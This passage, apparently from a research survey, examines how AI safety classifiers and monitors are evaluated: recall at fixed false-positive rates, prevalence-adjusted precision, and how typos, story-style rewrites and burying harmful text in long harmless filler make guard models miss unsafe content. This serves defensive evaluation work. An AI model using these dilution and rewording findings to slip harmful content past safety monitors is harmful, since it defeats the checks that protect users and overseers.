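Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found a similar gap between two models. LeanGuard is a BERT-style classifier with 395 million parameters that outputs only labels. Na trained it on the same 127,465 conversations used to train GuardReasoner-1B, a reasoning guard model about three times as large. Their F1 scores were too close to give much reason to prefer either, at 82.90 for LeanGuard (averaged over three training runs) and 82.05 for GuardReasoner. But at 1% FPR, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%.

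The gap arises because GuardReasoner ranks too many safe items among its most confident detections. Recalibrating its scores would not close the gap. As Na notes, recall at a fixed FPR depends only on how the scores rank the items, and corrections such as temperature scaling do not change that ranking.

The comparison doesn't prove that reasoning is to blame, because the two models also differ in design, size and earlier training. Na trained one Llama model with and without reasoning, and F1 was almost the same (81.35 and 81.42), but the published comparison at 1% FPR covers only LeanGuard and GuardReasoner. Chegini and colleagues provide better evidence about reasoning because they switched it on and off in the same model.

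Some of their figures rest on very few safe items. The published rates for the AegisSafetyTest test set are consistent with 232 unsafe prompts and 127 safe ones, so a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm. But the direction of the result is consistent. QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, had lower recall at 1% FPR with reasoning than without it on all nine sets.

### Testing at an assumed prevalence

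*PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains step-by-step records of AI agents at work, in matched ethical and unethical versions. A monitor sees only the steps before any openly unethical act and has to predict whether one will follow. Half of the records are unethical, but the researchers assume a prevalence of 8% in real use and calculate precision at that prevalence from each monitor's false-alarm and miss rates.

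The change of metric upends the ranking. Leaving out the model that generated the data, Gemma3-27B had the best F1 score on the balanced data. At 8% prevalence it had the lowest precision of the seven monitors in the main comparison:

| Monitor | F1 on balanced data | Unethical records missed | Precision at 8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
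| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% |

*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical records and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven monitors met both conditions.

The 8% comes from studies of how often users make malicious requests. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't the rate at which agents misbehave and call it the closest available substitute. Precision depends heavily on the assumed prevalence. The published figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct imply an FPR of about 0.8%, and with the same error rates, its precision would be 49% at a prevalence of 1% and 9% at 0.1%.

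GPT-5.4's perfect precision is also uncertain. The monitor raised no false alarms, but the benchmark has at most about 1,000 ethical records, and zero false alarms in 1,000 is compatible with a true FPR of up to 0.3%. At that FPR, precision would be about 95% at a prevalence of 8%, but only 19% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

In a medical competition described in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) compared 11 systems for spotting early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. They had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 abnormal ones, a much higher share of abnormal images than doctors would see in routine checks. To test the systems at low prevalence, they ran 1,000 rounds, and in each they kept all the normal images and randomly drew one abnormal image for every 100 normal ones. They measured precision at the threshold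 where a system caught 90% of the abnormal images. Several systems ranked the images well overall, but most had low precision.

Jaspers and colleagues fix recall rather than FPR because a missed cancer is so serious. An operator looking for threats of suicide could sensibly do the same.

### The precision-recall curve and the dispute about its area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against unsafe recall across all thresholds. Testers usually estimate the area under it with average precision. They set the threshold just low enough to catch each unsafe item in turn, calculate precision at each threshold, and average the results. In the small example from the first section, the unsafe items scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the safe ones scored 0.5 and 0.1. Precision is 100% at the first two thresholds and 75% at the third, so the estimated area is 0.92.

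Unlike AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve depends on prevalence. If the test set held ten copies of each safe item, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the precision-recall area would fall to 0.74. A classifier that scores items at random has an expected precision-recall area roughly equal to the share of unsafe items, so 0.5 may be a poor result on one test set and an excellent one on another.

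In 2024, Foo and Khoo evaluated LionGuard by the area under the precision-recall curve because unsafe texts were rare in their Singlish data. Only toxic language made up more than 1% of the texts, and the rarest category, encouraging self-harm, made up 0.06%. For unsafe content as a whole, LionGuard scored 0.819, compared with 0.675 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.588 for Perspective and 0.459 for Llama Guard. A version of LionGuard built on HateBERT, a model trained on offensive posts, scored 0.083, about the same as random guessing.

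These results favour LionGuard somewhat, because the same language models labelled both its training texts and the test texts. The figures for rare categories are also unreliable. Only 82 texts in the collection encouraged self-harm, so the test portion, 15% of the data, probably held about a dozen, too few for LionGuard's lead over OpenAI's service in that category (0.507 to 0.488) to mean much.

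LionGuard's score of 0.819 also doesn't describe its performance on ordinary traffic. At a threshold of 0.5, its precision was 63% and its recall 81%. If unsafe content made up 0.5% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 10%.

Many researchers go further and call the precision-recall area a better metric than AUC whenever one class is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with imbalanced data, still makes this argument, on the grounds that the more numerous normal items can dominate AUC, so that a large improvement in finding the rare ones barely changes it.

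McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They show that both areas are averages over the scores of the unsafe items. If t is the score of a random unsafe item, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and F(t) the share of all items scoring above t, then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

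Apart from the constant 1 − π, the only difference is the division by F(t). F(t) is small at high thresholds because few items score above them, so dividing by it gives more weight to false alarms among the highest scores.

For example, take ten items ranked by score, with unsafe ones in second and ninth place. The AUC is 0.50 and the precision-recall area is 0.36. Moving the first unsafe item from second place to first raises the AUC to 0.56 and the precision-recall area to 0.61. Moving the other from ninth to eighth also raises the AUC to 0.56, but it raises the precision-recall area only to 0.38.

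McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positive class is. They recommend AUC when nobody knows yet how people will use the model, and also when misses are serious, because the operator will then use a low threshold. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive drug trials.

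Precision-recall area can be unfair to groups with fewer positive cases, because a group with more of them tends to supply more of the high scores. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the precision-recall area helped mainly the first group, and in the more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the second. Choosing by AUC improved both. On four real data sets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar shares of positives, and the bias grew as the shares diverged, though this pattern rests on only eight comparisons. Still, a company choosing a classifier for several languages should check each language separately, since the overall precision-recall area could favour the languages with the most abuse.

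McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the general claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, guidance from 2024, agrees with them and finds no grounds for calling AUC misleading when events are rare. According to the guidance, the area under the precision-recall curve is usually lower because it measures something else, not because AUC exaggerates performance.

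The proof shows that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area, but it doesn't weaken the case for strict thresholds. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms has good reason to care most about mistakes among the highest scores, and AUC gives those no extra weight. If the operator knows the highest FPR it can accept, recall at that FPR is easier to interpret than either area and doesn't change with the share of unsafe items in the test set.

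### Scarce examples in training

Unsafe examples can be scarce in the training data, in the test data or in real traffic, and findings about one kind of scarcity may not apply to the others. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied scarcity in the training data. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using one to ten positive examples, and compared adding an equal number of negative examples with adding all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

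For the five best types of probe, the extra negative examples raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. They also raised recall at 1% FPR by an average of 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives barely improved AUC.

The test sets were half positive and half negative. That doesn't distort AUC or recall at a fixed FPR, but it means the study doesn't measure how many of a probe's alarms would be correct in real traffic. Even a recall of 90% at 1% FPR would give a precision of only 8% if one message in 1,000 were positive, as for Classifier A. The test was also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only items that the underlying language model could already answer correctly.

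One of their results shows why AUC isn't enough. When they tried the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall at 1% FPR by 3.1 points, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have called the change an improvement.

### Practical objections

Very low false positive rates are hard to measure. In a test set with 1,000 safe items, a limit of 0.1% allows one false alarm, so one or two odd messages determine the threshold. Even with 10,000 safe items and ten false alarms, a 95% confidence interval for the true FPR runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Classifier B's precision could then be anywhere from 31% to 62%. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 safe items with no false alarms.

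Prevalence is just as hard to estimate. If one message in 1,000 is unsafe, a team that labels 10,000 random messages will find only about ten unsafe ones, so its estimate will be imprecise. Prevalence also changes. In 2026, for example, Meta reported a rise in violent content. A tester who doesn't know the prevalence should report precision at several plausible values.

An operator with access to real traffic can avoid much of this work by labelling only what the classifier flags. Out of 100,000 ordinary messages, Classifier B would flag about 180. If reviewers found that 100 of them were safe, precision would be 44%. The FPR would be about 0.1%, because nearly all 100,000 messages are safe. The operator could then add typos to the same messages and review the new flags. Labelling only flagged messages doesn't measure recall, because nobody checks the messages that pass. The operator still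 needs a separate set of labelled unsafe messages for that.

If a classifier returns only a verdict, a tester can calculate its two error rates and its precision at any prevalence, but can't move its threshold to reach 1% FPR. For Llama Guard, Foo and Khoo could use the probability of the first word of the verdict as a score, but a closed service may not reveal that probability.

Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute for using its word probabilities. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a number from 0 to 100 with each verdict. Without reasoning, average recall at 1% FPR was 10.0% with the stated numbers and 30.6% with the word probabilities, and on five of the nine test sets the stated numbers gave a recall of zero. The two kinds of score ranked most items similarly, but the model tended to repeat a few round values. If 5% of safe items share the highest value,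 any threshold that flags one of them flags them all, so the only way to stay within 1% FPR is to flag nothing.

What "1% FPR" means also depends on the safe items used to measure it. One of the nine test sets, XSTest, was designed to provoke excessive caution, so its safe items are harder to classify than ordinary messages. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of them might flag far fewer than 1% of everyday requests. Recall at 1% FPR on such a benchmark is useful for comparing models, but it probably understates how much unsafe content a classifier could catch at 1% FPR on real traffic.

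Not every classifier needs a very low FPR. In the two-stage system that Kramár and colleagues tried, a probe that needs little compute passes its uncertain cases to a language model, so a false alarm from the probe uses some extra compute but doesn't block anyone. Such a probe could run at an FPR of several percent if the second stage corrects most of the probe's mistakes. The strict limit then applies to the whole system, and a tester who adds noise should measure the false alarms that remain after both stages.

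## Whether noise causes missed harm or false alarms

In published tests, noise often affects a classifier's rates of missed harm and false alarms differently, so a single score such as balanced accuracy may not describe the damage well. The same typos can make one guard model miss harmful requests and another block harmless ones, and some kinds of noise increase one error rate while reducing the other.

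Whether noise causes missed harm or false alarms depends on how it changes the classifier's scores. Noise that lowers most scores has the same effect as raising the threshold, causing more misses but fewer false alarms. Noise that raises most scores does the opposite, and noise that changes scores at random usually increases both kinds of error.

### A typo in every keyword

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and two set-ups of Mistral, a general-purpose language model, on 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts. They used a program to pick out the keywords in each prompt, then put one random typo in each keyword. They tried deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters, and a mixture of these, taking the inserted and replacement letters from neighbouring keys on a US keyboard.

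The table shows the effect of replaced letters on eight of the models, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published error rates:

| Model | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% → 0% | 3% → 62% | 0.980 → 0.690 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% → 1% | 1% → 27% | 0.995 → 0.860 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% → 1% | 1% → 19% | 0.990 → 0.900 |
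| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% → 13% | 0% → 2% | 0.995 → 0.925 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% → 23% | 1% → 3% | 0.980 → 0.870 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0% → 8% | 1% → 1% | 0.995 → 0.955 |
| MD-Judge | 3% → 28% | 0% → 0% | 0.985 → 0.860 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0.860 → 0.785 |

Granite Guardian 3 2B catches all 100 unsafe prompts with typos, while Llama Guard 3 8B catches 87. Typos seem to have slightly improved Granite Guardian's detection of unsafe prompts. But it also flags 62 of the 100 safe prompts with typos, so its balanced accuracy is far lower than Llama Guard's.

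Suppose 10,000 prompts all contain typos like these and 100 of them are unsafe. At the same error rates, Llama Guard 3 8B would catch 87 unsafe prompts and flag 198 safe ones. Granite Guardian 3 2B would catch all 100 but flag 6,138 safe ones, so a chatbot that blocked every flagged prompt would refuse most of the safe prompts with typos.

Typos increased false alarms in all four Granite Guardian models. On average, their false alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 34%, while their miss rate stayed below 1%. In the other 11 models, the average miss rate rose from 9% to 26%, while the false alarm rate stayed below 1%. The kind of typo had little effect on which type of error increased. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged at least 40% of the safe prompts with every kind of typo, and Llama Guard 3 8B never flagged more than 2%.

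Balanced accuracy gives Granite Guardian 3 8B and MD-Judge the same score, 0.86, even though they make opposite errors. Granite Guardian misses one unsafe prompt and flags 27 safe ones, while MD-Judge misses 28 unsafe prompts and flags no safe ones.

Bassani and Sanchez suggest, based on these and other altered prompts, that the Granite Guardian models have learned to treat text that departs from normal English as unsafe, whatever it means. The deliberate attacks in their training data might partly explain this, by teaching the models to flag odd spelling. They can't be the whole explanation, because MD-Judge was also trained on deliberate attacks and flagged none of the misspelled safe prompts.

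With 100 prompts of each kind, only the large differences are convincing. Granite Guardian 3 2B's 62 false alarms give a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 71%. Llama Guard 3 8B's two false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 7%, so an operator with a limit of 1% couldn't tell whether the model meets it. The unsafe prompts were also blatant, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that models that did well on them may do worse on subtler requests.

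### Chatbot responses in another style

Rewriting a response in a different style can also change the balance between missed harm and false alarms. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) studied four models that label chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. They took 100 responses, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labeled unsafe. They then had a language model rewrite each response as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story.

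People who had not seen the original labels then labelled the rewritten responses, a direct check that few noise tests include. Their labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news reports.

Stories had the largest effect. The published rates imply these counts, out of 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses:

| Judge | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Accuracy |
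|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge (based on Llama 2) | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 83% → 75% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 70% → 63% |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 93% → 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 92% → 90% |

The story style made three of the judges miss more unsafe responses and flag fewer safe ones. WildGuard and Llama Guard each lost two points of accuracy, but WildGuard missed five more unsafe responses, while Llama Guard missed one fewer and raised three more false alarms.

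The other styles had smaller effects. In the news style, HarmBench's judge missed 12 unsafe responses instead of 6, Llama Guard flagged two more safe responses, and no other error count changed by more than one. With lists, all four judges became slightly more accurate. HarmBench's judge raised three fewer false alarms but missed one more unsafe response, and the other three judges each made one fewer error.

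The result for HarmBench's judge is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few responses. The judge had missed only six unsafe responses before the rewriting, so at most six could have changed from missed to caught. In that least favourable case, 18 responses must have changed from caught to missed. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur by chance about 1% of the time, or 2% counting both directions. The evidence that stories make Llama Guard stricter is much weaker, because three extra false alarms would occur by chance at least one time in eight.

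Half of the test responses were unsafe, so accuracy here equals balanced accuracy and falls when misses rise by more than false alarms drop. In real traffic, the same changes in error rates could easily raise accuracy. If 1% of responses were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same as in the test, the story style would raise the accuracy of HarmBench's judge from 78.1% to 85.8% while tripling its misses. The judge's accuracy would rise whenever fewer than 25% of responses were unsafe.

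Other benign changes tend to push verdicts towards "safe" too. Encyclopaedia passages did so in the study by She and colleagues. In the test by Pinneri and Louizos, paraphrases overturned far more of the confident "unsafe" verdicts than of the confident "safe" ones.

### Harmful text in long documents

The largest measured shift towards "safe" comes from adding harmless text. *LongGuard*, published in August 2026, took short labelled prompts and chatbot responses from 17 public data sets and placed each one inside neutral passages from English Wikipedia, producing texts of 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the filler harmless, it first removed any passage flagged by at least one of several guard models. At each of the eight lengths, the test set has 2,200 texts with an unsafe item and 1,600 with a safe one.

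The team tested 15 configurations, counting the strict and loose settings of some models separately. Unsafe recall was on average 50 percentage points lower for the longest texts than for the shortest, while safe recall hardly changed. According to the paper's text, safe recall fell by an average of 1.3 points, but the figures in its table average to a rise of 1.3.

Safe recall changed much more in individual configurations than on average. It rose by 3 to 17 points in 11 of them and fell by 1 to 32 points in the other four, where some of the outputs were unreadable. In the 11 where it rose, unsafe recall fell by 41 to 66 points, but longer texts would still raise plain accuracy in all 11 if 1% of texts were unsafe.

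ShieldGemma-9B is the clearest case. The last two rows of the table are calculated from its published recalls:

| Words in the text | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall | 41.5% | 21.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe recall | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy at 1% prevalence | 95.2% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

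By 16,384 words, ShieldGemma labels every text safe, and its accuracy at 1% prevalence has risen from 95.2% to 99.0%. A tester who reported only accuracy would conclude that the model works best on very long documents. Accuracy would also rise at any other prevalence below about 9%.

Precision can also fail to reveal missed harm. Between the shortest and longest texts, Llama Guard 3 8B's unsafe recall fell from 66.1% to 14.5%, and its false positive rate fell from 7.9% to 1.8%. If 1% of texts were unsafe, its precision would be 7.8% on the shortest texts and 7.7% on the longest. An operator who checked only flagged texts would see almost the same share of false alarms in both groups and might not notice that the model misses most of the harmful texts in the longest group.

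GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fails less badly on long texts. It still caught 68.9% of the unsafe texts at 32,768 words, down from 83.7%, and its safe recall fell by only about one percentage point.

### Dilution and length

A guard model could miss harm in a long document because the harmful part is such a small share of it, which the researchers call dilution, or because the model handles long inputs badly in general. To separate the two causes, they made a second set of texts that were just as long but contained only the harmful item, repeated, so that nothing diluted the harm.

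Averaged over 13 configurations, unsafe recall fell 51 points with Wikipedia filler (from 76.0% to 25.1%) and 18 points with repetition (from 85.4% to 67.5%), so dilution accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss with filler. This split is approximate because repetition gives the model many chances to detect the harm and produces text unlike what people normally write.

The way language models use attention offers an explanation. When a model computes its verdict, it gives a weight to every word or word fragment in its input, and the weights add up to 1. More filler therefore means more competition for the same total. If the text has h harmful words and f filler words, and the model gives each harmful word k times the weight of a filler word, then

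share of attention on the harmful words = k × h / (k × h + f)

With 100 harmful words and k at 10, the harmful words receive 87% of the attention in a 256-word text but 3% in a 32,768-word text. This simplified calculation ignores the model's instructions, which also receive attention.

The researchers measured attention in six guard models at the point where each model produces its verdict. From the shortest texts to the longest, the share of attention on the harmful item fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting value, a much smaller drop than in the example, probably because some parts of each model keep attending to the harmful words. The raw score for "unsafe" minus the raw score for "safe" also shrank in all six models, and in several it often became negative, which changes the verdict to "safe". Neither change appeared consistently in the texts made of repetitions.

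Attention and recall could fall together without one causing the other, so the researchers also changed what the models could see. On texts of about 8,000 words or more, the six models caught 47.8% of the harmful items. Recall rose to 70.2% when the researchers hid everything except the harmful item and the model's instructions. When they hid the harmful item and left an equal amount of filler visible, the models still answered "unsafe" 24.0% of the time. Those answers can't be real detections, so some of the 70.2% may be accidental too.

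In a more targeted intervention, they increased attention to the harmful item eightfold in the few attention components that normally focus on it. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen components did not improve it. This is good evidence that attention plays a causal role, although the gain is small compared with the recall lost to long texts.

Unsafe recall also fell with filler other than English encyclopaedia articles. Between the shortest and longest texts, the average across the six models dropped by 41 points with real chatbot conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia.

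General-purpose language models have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three of them by giving them numbered lists of up to 200 sentences and asking for the numbers of the harmful ones. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision. The fall in recall is the better evidence of dilution, because precision would fall anyway as harmful sentences became a smaller share of the list.

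When given one sentence at a time, the models instead flagged too many harmless sentences. On a collection of online comments, 11% of them toxic, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences but flagged 37% of all sentences. In longer lists, it flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often chose the wrong ones. A test on single sentences would therefore suggest that its main fault is false alarms, even though it also misses a good deal of harm in long lists.

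### Unreadable verdicts

A guard model gives its verdict as text, which another program has to interpret. With very long inputs, some models produce output that the program can't read as "safe" or "unsafe". *LongGuard* counts unreadable output as an error whatever the correct label is, so such output is a miss if the input was unsafe and a false alarm if it was safe.

At 32,768 words, WildGuard caught 2 of the 2,200 unsafe texts and passed 911 of the 1,600 safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.285. A program that labels everything safe would get 0.50. Reversing a classifier's verdicts would normally improve a score this far below 0.50, but it wouldn't help here because 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs contained no usable verdict.

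A deployed system can't follow the same scoring rule, because it doesn't know the correct label. It has to choose one response to unreadable output, and WildGuard's error rates would depend heavily on the choice:

- If the system blocks the text, safe recall stays at 57%. Unsafe recall rises to at least 37%, because 1,509 outputs were unreadable and at most 689 of them can have come from safe texts.
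- If the system lets the text through, unsafe recall stays at 0.1%. Safe recall rises and could approach 100%.

Neither choice makes WildGuard usable at this length, but one causes false alarms and the other misses harmful text. The system could also run the model again or send the text to a human reviewer. Testers should report how many unreadable outputs came from unsafe texts and how many from safe ones, so that operators can calculate the results of their own policy.

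In the four configurations where safe recall fell, unreadable output also explains most of the drop. In NemotronGuardV3-8B, for instance, safe recall fell from 86% to 54%, and 36% of the outputs at the longest length were unreadable. A developer who didn't know this might think the model had become too strict about long documents and raise its threshold, which would not fix the format of its answers.

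### Checking a document in chunks

If dilution causes most of the misses, a simple remedy is to cut the document into chunks, check each one and flag the document if any chunk is flagged. A harmful paragraph then makes up a large share of at least one chunk. In *LongGuard*, chunks of 128 words raised the average F1 score of six guard models on the longest texts from 0.40 to 0.77.

The drawback is that every chunk is another chance for a false alarm, just as every extra paraphrase is another chance for a flip. If the model wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless chunks, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless document is 15% with 32 chunks and 72% with 256. The measured false positive rates of the six models follow the same pattern:

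| Words per chunk | Text of 256 words | Text of 4,096 words | Text of 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22% | 44% | 75% |
| 128 | 18% | 35% | 58% |
| 256 | 14% | 28% | 45% |
| 512 | 14% | 22% | 35% |

With 128-word chunks, the rise from 18% to 58% would require only about one false alarm per 400 extra chunks. Real documents may cause false alarms more often, because the researchers had already removed any filler that guard models flagged.

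The researchers therefore vary the chunk size with the length of the text, and choose it separately for prompts and responses. Their method first checks the whole text and uses chunks only if the verdict is "safe". On held-out texts, it raised average F1 from 0.65 to 0.82 but also raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. The models processed 1.4 times as much text for the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as much for the longest.

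Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the traffic is unsafe. Judging by the published averages, unsafe recall rose from roughly 53% to 84%. If 100 of 10,000 texts were unsafe, the method would catch about 30 more of them but also flag about 1,240 more safe texts, or around 40 extra false alarms for each extra catch. F1 looks much better in the test partly because 58% of the test texts are unsafe.

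The benefit also varies between models. F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.83 for NemotronGuardV3-8B, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for PolyGuard-7B, which already performed better on long texts. An operator should measure the gain for its own model before adding the extra processing.

The researchers also tested sharpening the attention components that focus on harmful text, which operators can do only if they have access to the model's internals. This raised F1 less, to 0.76, but the false positive rate rose only to 21.9%, and the models processed at most 1.8 times as much text.

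### Probes on very long prompts

Probes face the same trade-off because they have to combine the scores for every word fragment in a prompt into a single score. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and set their thresholds without using any long prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts that also contained large amounts of harmless code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 word fragments.

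The table compares three ways of combining the scores. The false positive rates are for ordinary traffic:

| How the probe combines scores | Short: missed | Short: false alarms | Long: missed | Long: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Sum of the 20 highest scores, one from each of 20 scoring rules | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring fragments | 8.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

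On short prompts, the three designs have similar error rates. On long ones, the averaging probe misses almost every harmful prompt, because a short harmful request barely changes an average over so much code. The probe that uses the highest scores misses none but flags most harmless prompts, since some fragments in a long text will score high by chance. Averaging over ten neighbouring fragments works much better, because an isolated high score counts for less and distant code can't dilute a harmful passage.

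Balanced accuracy on long prompts is 0.50 for the first design and 0.59 for the second. These scores are low enough to reject both designs, but they don't show that the two fail in opposite ways.

### Training on long and noisy text

Developers can also include noise and long inputs in the training data. For *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on texts of up to 32,000 word fragments and added typos, rewording and other changes to the data. They tested it on 282 long documents and conversations, having inserted unsafe content into about half of them. The model caught 96% of the unsafe texts and flagged 1% of the safe ones.

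When the model wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, the share of unsafe texts it missed rose from 4% to 22%, while false alarms on safe texts fell from one or two to none. Precision rose from 99% to 100%, so an operator who looked only at precision would choose this setting, which is the wrong one for almost any purpose.

The result without reasoning is far better than most of those in *LongGuard*, but the two papers use different test texts, and those in *AprielGuard* were built by its own developers. *AprielGuard* reports no results for other guard models on the same documents, or for a version of its own model trained only on short, clean text, so it isn't clear how much of the high recall comes from the training data and how much from an easier test.

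## Whether the added noise is harmless and what its level means

Suppose a guard model catches 90% of unsafe messages when the text is clean and 70% when a fifth of the words contain typos. The drop is evidence that the model is unreliable only if the messages are still recognisably unsafe. It matters to an operator only if real users' messages contain close to that many typos. A noise curve doesn't show whether either condition holds, so the tester has to check them separately.

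### What a wrong label does to the result

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes the first condition, that the true label stays the same, in its formal definition of a perturbation that can expose a classifier's error. If h\*(x) is the true label of an input x and δ is the change to x, then h\*(x + δ) must equal h\*(x).

Suppose noise changes the correct label for a share e of the items and the tester keeps the old labels. Measured accuracy then differs from true accuracy by at most e, because the old and new labels disagree only on those items. A perfect classifier would score 1 − e. If e is 5%, a 3-point drop under noise could be due entirely to the outdated labels.

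Single-letter typos rarely reverse the meaning of a message, but dropping a word can. Removing "never" from "I would never hurt him" turns it into a possible threat. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of small decision models, therefore leaves "not", "no", "never" and "without" unchanged when it adds typos.

### Three ways to check the labels

The easiest approach is to choose rules that should preserve meaning and assume that they do. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tests language models as judges of bias, changes only spelling and punctuation and keeps the original labels, but acknowledges that it did not verify them text by text. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark in Bangla, lets a noisy prompt keep its label only if the change preserves the request's intent. However, the automated checks it describes cover things like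 duplicates, row counts and sources, and would not detect a changed meaning. Good rules probably keep the label error small at low noise levels, but its size is unknown without a check, and it is likely to grow with the noise.

A second approach is to have a language model judge each pair of clean and noisy texts. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a program that applies 68 kinds of change to a text. Llama 3.3 70B judged that the meaning survived in 100% of formatting changes and 74% of changes to words, such as typos, synonyms and dropped stop words. As a control, Tran included changes that do alter the content, and the model still judged that 15% of those preserved the meaning.

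The control allows a rough correction. If the judge accepts every text whose meaning survived and 15% of the others, the meaning survived in (0.74 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or 69%, of the texts with changed words. The judge may miss subtle changes of meaning more often than the blatant ones in the control. In one published example, it accepted a question whose opening had changed from "What is the capital of France" to "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning.

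The result also depends on what the judge is asked. Tran's judge often rejected prompts with an added emotional opening, even though the task had not changed. David and colleagues asked their judge whether the user's intent had changed, which is closer to what a safety label depends on. The judge rated the intent unchanged in 94.6% of pairs. The intent may have changed in the other 5.4%, and the judge may also have made mistakes.

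The third approach is to ask people, as Eiras and colleagues did with their rewritten responses. For each kind of change in *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, three people who had not seen the original labels examined 200 altered items. They decided whether each question was still answerable and, if so, chose an answer. Hiding the labels is sensible, and so is hiding the clean version, because anyone who has read a clean message can use it to decipher the noisy one.

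*INFACT* calculates label preservation only for answerable items, so the share of all items that are answerable and keep their label is the product of the two rates. If 90% of items were answerable and 95% of those kept their label, 85.5% of the noisy test set would be sound.

Human checks are usually small. In *EST-PRM* (2026), which concerns models that grade mathematical reasoning, three annotators examined 500 altered solutions. For one of the three kinds of change, they found 3.6% of the solutions invalid. If a third of the 500 were of that kind, that is six solutions, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people checked 128 labels in a safety data set, and one agreed with all of them. Even full agreement on 128 labels is compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%.

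People also disagree about clean messages. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had ten people label each item in a sample, and they agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time on average. The tester should therefore have the same kind of annotators label both noisy and clean messages, without telling them which are clean. If they agreed with the original labels on 78% of noisy messages and 82% of clean ones, noise would account for only about 4 of the 22 points of disagreement on noisy messages.

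### Discarding items

Testers can remove altered items with doubtful labels. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), for example, discards any pair of mathematics problems in which the change introduced ambiguity. This is reasonable as long as the decision to remove an item doesn't depend on the classifier's verdict.

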